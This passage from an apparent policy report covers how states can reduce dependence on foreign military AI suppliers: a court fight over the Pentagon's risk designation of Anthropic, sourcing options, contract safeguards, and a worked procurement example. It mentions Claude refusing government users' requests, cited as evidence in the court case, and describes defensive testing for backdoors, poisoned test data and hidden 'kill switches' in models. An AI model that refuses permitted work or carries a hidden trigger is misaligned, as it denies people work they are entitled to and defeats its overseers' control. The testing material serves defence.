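Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had meant no harm. It relied on examples in which Claude had refused requests from government users. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

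The two courts described this evidence differently. Lin noted that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for national security work, and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive asked about an operation, but the company took no action and Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object. The majority thought past refusals justified concern about future ones, even if the company had resolved each case.

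The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. They accepted that the department could cut ties with Anthropic entirely rather than check Claude's uses one system at a time.

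Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms in good faith.

According to the National Law Review, ordinary companies could now qualify, such as a software provider that can cut off a customer who does not pay, or a developer that can send out updates. The majority's reading describes supplier power accurately, since those companies could disrupt a customer. But it is less useful as a test for excluding suppliers, because nearly every software vendor would meet it and the government could choose which ones to punish.

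### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), considers this one more likely to succeed than most because one judge dissented and the California court reached a different conclusion. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

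The request was still pending in late November, so the exclusion under Section 4713 remains in force. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clause may have to find, report and remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. Some may drop the products altogether, because it is unclear whether the ban covers indirect support for a military contract, such as an accounting program.

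Vetting for foreign ties would not have prevented this dispute. Anthropic was an American company with a top-secret clearance, and it could still decide what Claude would learn to refuse, what its contract would prohibit and what the next version would contain. The Pentagon could respond by cancelling contracts, going to court and threatening to compel supply. Another government that licenses an American model has much weaker remedies. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, and if Washington forced a developer to change its model, a foreign customer might not find out.

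## How a dependent state can reduce its exposure

A government that depends on a foreign AI developer can rarely change how the developer behaves, but it can choose what to buy, on what terms, and who checks the result. Few governments can avoid buying. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, a policy brief from the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy, license and operate advanced military AI without developing their own. Even rich countries would struggle to build the whole supply chain themselves, because a few mostly American companies supply the most powerful AI chips, according to Defence Connect's *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question*.

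### Ways to source military AI

France relies heavily on its own industry. Its defence ministry favours models from the French company Mistral AI, and a language-model service on its secure network has more than 100,000 users, according to *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. But the American company Hewlett-Packard designed the ministry's AI supercomputer, which runs on Nvidia chips. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI and also uses Nvidia chips.

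A supplier can end a hosted service in an afternoon, but chips that a military owns keep working after the seller's government bans exports, unless they contain a hidden shutdown switch. The military would fall behind gradually, over years. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls building on foreign chips a more expensive version of the same problem, which goes too far for a military that owns its computers.

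Running a foreign model on national computers costs less than building a national model. ORF Middle East's *Technology Sovereignty After Conflict* advises middle powers to accept foreign base models for now, but to control where the data is, how they deploy and fine-tune the models, and who governs their use. Local hosting keeps officers' questions private, though it does not remove a backdoor. It also avoids some of the physical risk of shared commercial data centres, such as the Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that Iranian drones hit during the 2026 war. A state can decide how to defend its own data centre, although an enemy can still strike it.

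Using several suppliers makes a cut-off less damaging. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists this kind of hedging among its four strategies. A British parliamentary committee also wants the government to be able to choose individual suppliers, according to Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*.

Using several suppliers makes a complete cutoff less likely, but each one is another possible source of leaks. If each of three suppliers had a 2% chance a year of leaking secrets, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. If each also had a 2% chance a year of cutting off service, for unrelated reasons, all three would do so in the same year only about once in 125,000 years. But the reasons may be related, since one US government order could stop three American suppliers at once.

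Allies can share the cost of developing a system. In July 2026 the French and German leaders agreed to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from Arcadia, France's rival to Maven (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). But by September, internal notes showed that Berlin feared swapping an American dependency for a French one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*). mitk.am's *Գերմանիան վախենում է, որ Ֆրանսիայի մրցակից Palantir-ը կարող է նոր կախվածություն ստեղծել* (2026) reports that the German assessment found that only French defence companies supply Arcadia's data and technology. A joint fighter project between France, Germany and Spain had collapsed earlier that year.

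Partners can reduce this risk if each holds the full source code and can build the system alone. They could also buy from one another, and Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* argues that binding commitments to do so would give their companies steady customers, revenue and operational data.

A military can also keep AI out of its most sensitive work. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says buyers should first ask whether a method without AI could do the job. An army might let a model sort drone footage but keep its war plans and the names of its intelligence agents on systems that no model can read. This separation fails if an officer pastes a plan into a chatbot, so the approved tools have to be good enough that staff don't look for others.

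| Choice | Cost | Performance | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building at home | Highest, and takes years | Probably behind the leaders at first | Foreign chips, public training data and the state's own insiders |
| Running a foreign model locally | Computers and skilled staff | Good at first, but ages without new versions | Whatever the developer trained into it |
| Several suppliers | Separate integration and testing for each | Best available tool for each task | More companies with access, perhaps under one government |
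| Joint development | Shared, but with slow negotiations | Depends on whether the partners agree | The partner that controls the code |
| No AI in sensitive functions | More staff time | Slower | Data that people copy into other systems |

A state can combine these measures. For example, it could run a foreign model on its own servers for routine analysis, keep a second supplier ready, develop a few critical tools with allies and plan its most secret operations by hand.

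### The case for buying the best

Self-reliance can leave soldiers with a worse system. CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* reports that NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters he had yet to find anything that combined such diverse data as flexibly as Palantir's Maven. A person familiar with Germany's shortlist, which leaves Palantir out, said the candidates would not match its software but should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year.

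Waiting for a national system also carries risk. In September 2026 Germany was comparing 30 tools, most of them German, and expected a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028 (The Straits Times, *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027*, 2026; Moise, *Germania testează 30 de sisteme AI*, 2026). CNA reported that it had narrowed the field to a handful by mid-November. NATO officials have warned that Russia could be able to launch a large assault on the alliance as early as 2029, which would leave little time to find faults in the new system. Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, also points out that German forces always fight in alliances, so a national system has to exchange data with Maven, which NATO headquarters uses.

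The performance gap justifies buying abroad if a cut-off is unlikely. Suppose the foreign system is worth 100 points when it works and the national one 80. The foreign system is worth more on average unless the chance of losing it when the army needs it exceeds 20%. If that chance is 5%, the foreign system is worth 95 points on average alone and 99 with the national one as a backup. The backup adds only four points on average, but it gives the army a system worth 80 in the 5% of cases when the army would otherwise have nothing.

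A supplier is most likely to withdraw in a crisis that divides its government from the buyer's, so the buyer needs to estimate the risk of a cut-off in that crisis rather than in an ordinary year. The calculation instead treats a cut-off as a random event. It also leaves out espionage, which can do damage while the system works perfectly.

Combat experience deserves weight because it exposes faults that a test range does not. But it was gained on other armies' terrain and against their enemies, and it does not rule out a backdoor. A widely used system also gives an enemy more reason to look for a trick that works against all its users. National systems can also improve in use. Goussac and Boulanin describe how Ukraine began the war with imported and adapted commercial drones, then moved to domestic production, still mostly with foreign parts. Few states would want to learn through war, so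 a peacetime army has to give a national system to real units early and expect it to fail sometimes.

### Terms to settle before signing

Argüello's annex lists five questions for a buyer. Who controls updates and remote access? Which foreign laws, sanctions or government orders could affect the system? Can the state audit, test and explain it? If something goes wrong, who reports it, who investigates and who can stop the system? Can the state leave without losing abilities it needs?

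A buyer can turn the answers into contract terms, but a contract cannot override the law of the supplier's country. If a court orders a supplier to hand over data and keep quiet, a promise to notify the customer won't protect the customer. Compensation for breach of contract also won't restore a targeting system during a war. The buyer therefore needs to back each term with a measure that works without the supplier's cooperation.

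| Subject | Contract term | The army's own safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The supplier names every government that can give it orders, and reports any change of owner within ten days | Encrypting stored data with keys the supplier does not hold |
| Subcontractors | The supplier lists every firm involved, including labelling firms, and asks before adding one | Checking the list and refusing firms |
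| Data access | The supplier sees no operational data without written approval, and trains on it only with separate permission | Issuing and closing the accounts itself |
| Updates | The supplier explains each change and supports the previous version for a year | Installing updates itself, after testing |
| Audit | The army's staff can examine the weights, code, test records and list of training sources | Employing people who can understand them |
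| Suspension | The army can stop the system at once, while the supplier must give a year's notice and cannot withdraw during a conflict | Keeping a copy that runs without the supplier |
| Exit | The army receives its data in open formats, the interface documents and a licence for the last approved version | Practising without the supplier every year |

The ban on withdrawal during a conflict and the duty to disclose changes follow Gupta's proposals. The periods in the table are only examples.

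A small buyer will not get every term it wants. Gupta writes that India bought French Rafale fighters without the source code for their radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so it needs French authorisation to integrate its own weapons. A buyer in a weak position should insist first on installing updates itself and on having a copy of the software that runs offline, because both still help if the supplier breaks the agreement. Argüello suggests that states develop model clauses together, which would spare each ministry from drafting its own against a large company's lawyers.

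Buyers can test some of their suppliers' promises. According to CNA, Palantir says the Maven system NATO uses has no "kill switch". An army could write that promise into its contract, then disconnect its copy from all outside networks for a month and see what stops working. This would expose a system that needs the supplier's permission to run, but not one programmed to stop working on a later date.

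### Staff who can judge the supplier's work

Most of these safeguards need people who understand the system. A supervisor who cannot read an engineer's commands, as with many of Microsoft's digital escorts, can record the session but cannot recognize and block a harmful command. Likewise, a right to audit the system is useless if nobody in the ministry can interpret the code.

Without such staff, a customer may also come to depend on the supplier's people. TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts* reports that Swiss army experts feared Palantir specialists might have to stay on site permanently, which would limit the army's freedom to act in a crisis. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need either their own technical experts or trusted outside evaluators. Britain has taken a step in this direction with its AI Model Arena, a pilot that compares models against defence benchmarks.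 The British company Advai helped develop it.

A national team of eight or ten people can measure accuracy on the army's own footage, check that a supposedly offline system makes no outside connections, read maintenance scripts and compare a new version with the old one. It can also watch for what Gupta calls a "soft kill switch", when a supplier quietly slows a hosted service or makes it less accurate. For example, it could send the same 1,000 labelled pictures every week, mixed with ordinary requests. An unchanged model should give nearly the same answers each time, so a fall from 800 correct answers to 740 would need an explanation.

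The team cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. If it adds 300 randomly chosen marks to pictures of tanks and the model still recognises every tank, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such marks make it miss a tank. But an attacker needs only one mark and can choose one the team would never try. The team also cannot vet the supplier's staff or inspect training pictures it never receives.

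Small states could share much of this work. Test footage and methods are cheaper to pool than a whole targeting system, and one ally may have filmed vehicles that another has never seen.

### One purchase from start to finish

In this invented example, a mid-sized army with a test team of eight buys a foreign-built target-recognition system for 200 reconnaissance drones. The software marks vehicles in the video, and an officer uses this and other evidence to decide what to do about them.

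**Acceptance testing.** Bishop, a security manager at the US Army command that handles arms sales, argues in *Beyond the Buzzwords* (2025) that organisations must define correct data and system states before they deploy tools to protect them. The team does this by filming 1,500 vehicles on the army's own ranges, half in summer and half in snow, and keeping the footage secret from the supplier. The contract requires the software to find at least 80% of the vehicles in each season.

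The software finds 660 of the 750 summer vehicles, or 88%, but only 570 of the 750 in snow, or 76%. The overall score of 82% would have hidden the problem. Chance could shift the snow result by about three points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the low score. The army withholds part of the payment and gives the supplier other snow footage to train on. If the army handed over the test footage, the next version could score well without having improved.

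The team also runs ten hours of civilian traffic footage through the software to count false alarms, and searches the model's weights for a trigger. It finds none, but reports "no trigger found" rather than "no backdoor" because the search could have missed one. The army owns none of the enemy's tanks, so it borrows labeled footage of them from an ally. The team checks the labels itself, because a test set can also be wrong or poisoned.

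**Maintenance.** Three months later a ground server keeps crashing, and the supplier's engineer asks for remote access from abroad. The team opens a two-hour session on a copy of the server that holds only invented footage. The engineer sends a repair script, and a team member who reads it finds a line that would send the activity logs to an outside address. The engineer says this is routine diagnostics, which may be true. The team deletes the line, tests the rest on the copy, then runs it on the real server.

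If the engineer had sent a compiled program, which people cannot easily read, the team could have run it on the isolated copy and watched what it did. The team might still have missed an action that the program was set to take later.

After eight months the supplier delivers an updated version trained on the snow footage. The team verifies its signature, keeps the old version for rollback and repeats the tests. The new version finds 87% of the vehicles in summer and 85% in snow, so the army accepts it and pays the rest.

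The supplier wants to send a new version every month, but each full test takes the team three weeks, so monthly updates would occupy it for 36 weeks of the year. The army agrees to four updates a year, plus urgent security fixes with a shorter test. Updates may also require legal review. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether they can lawfully use a new weapon, but the treaty does not define "new", so it is hard to tell when updated software counts as a new weapon. The army decides to repeat the review whenever an update adds a type of target.

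In the fourth year, a company from a country the army distrusts buys the supplier. The contract requires the supplier to report the sale, and the army decides to switch suppliers. It runs the last approved version of the software offline for 18 months while another firm trains a replacement on the army's own labelled footage. Officers have practised working without the software every year, so reconnaissance slows but does not stop.

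The team closes the supplier's accounts, replaces passwords and keys, and wipes the hardware it retires. The supplier certifies that it has deleted the army's footage, but the team cannot search every computer the company owns. Deleting the snow footage also would not remove what the supplier's models learned from it, and the new owner may sell those models to other armies. The army can limit that loss only at the start, by withholding footage of vehicles it wants to keep secret.
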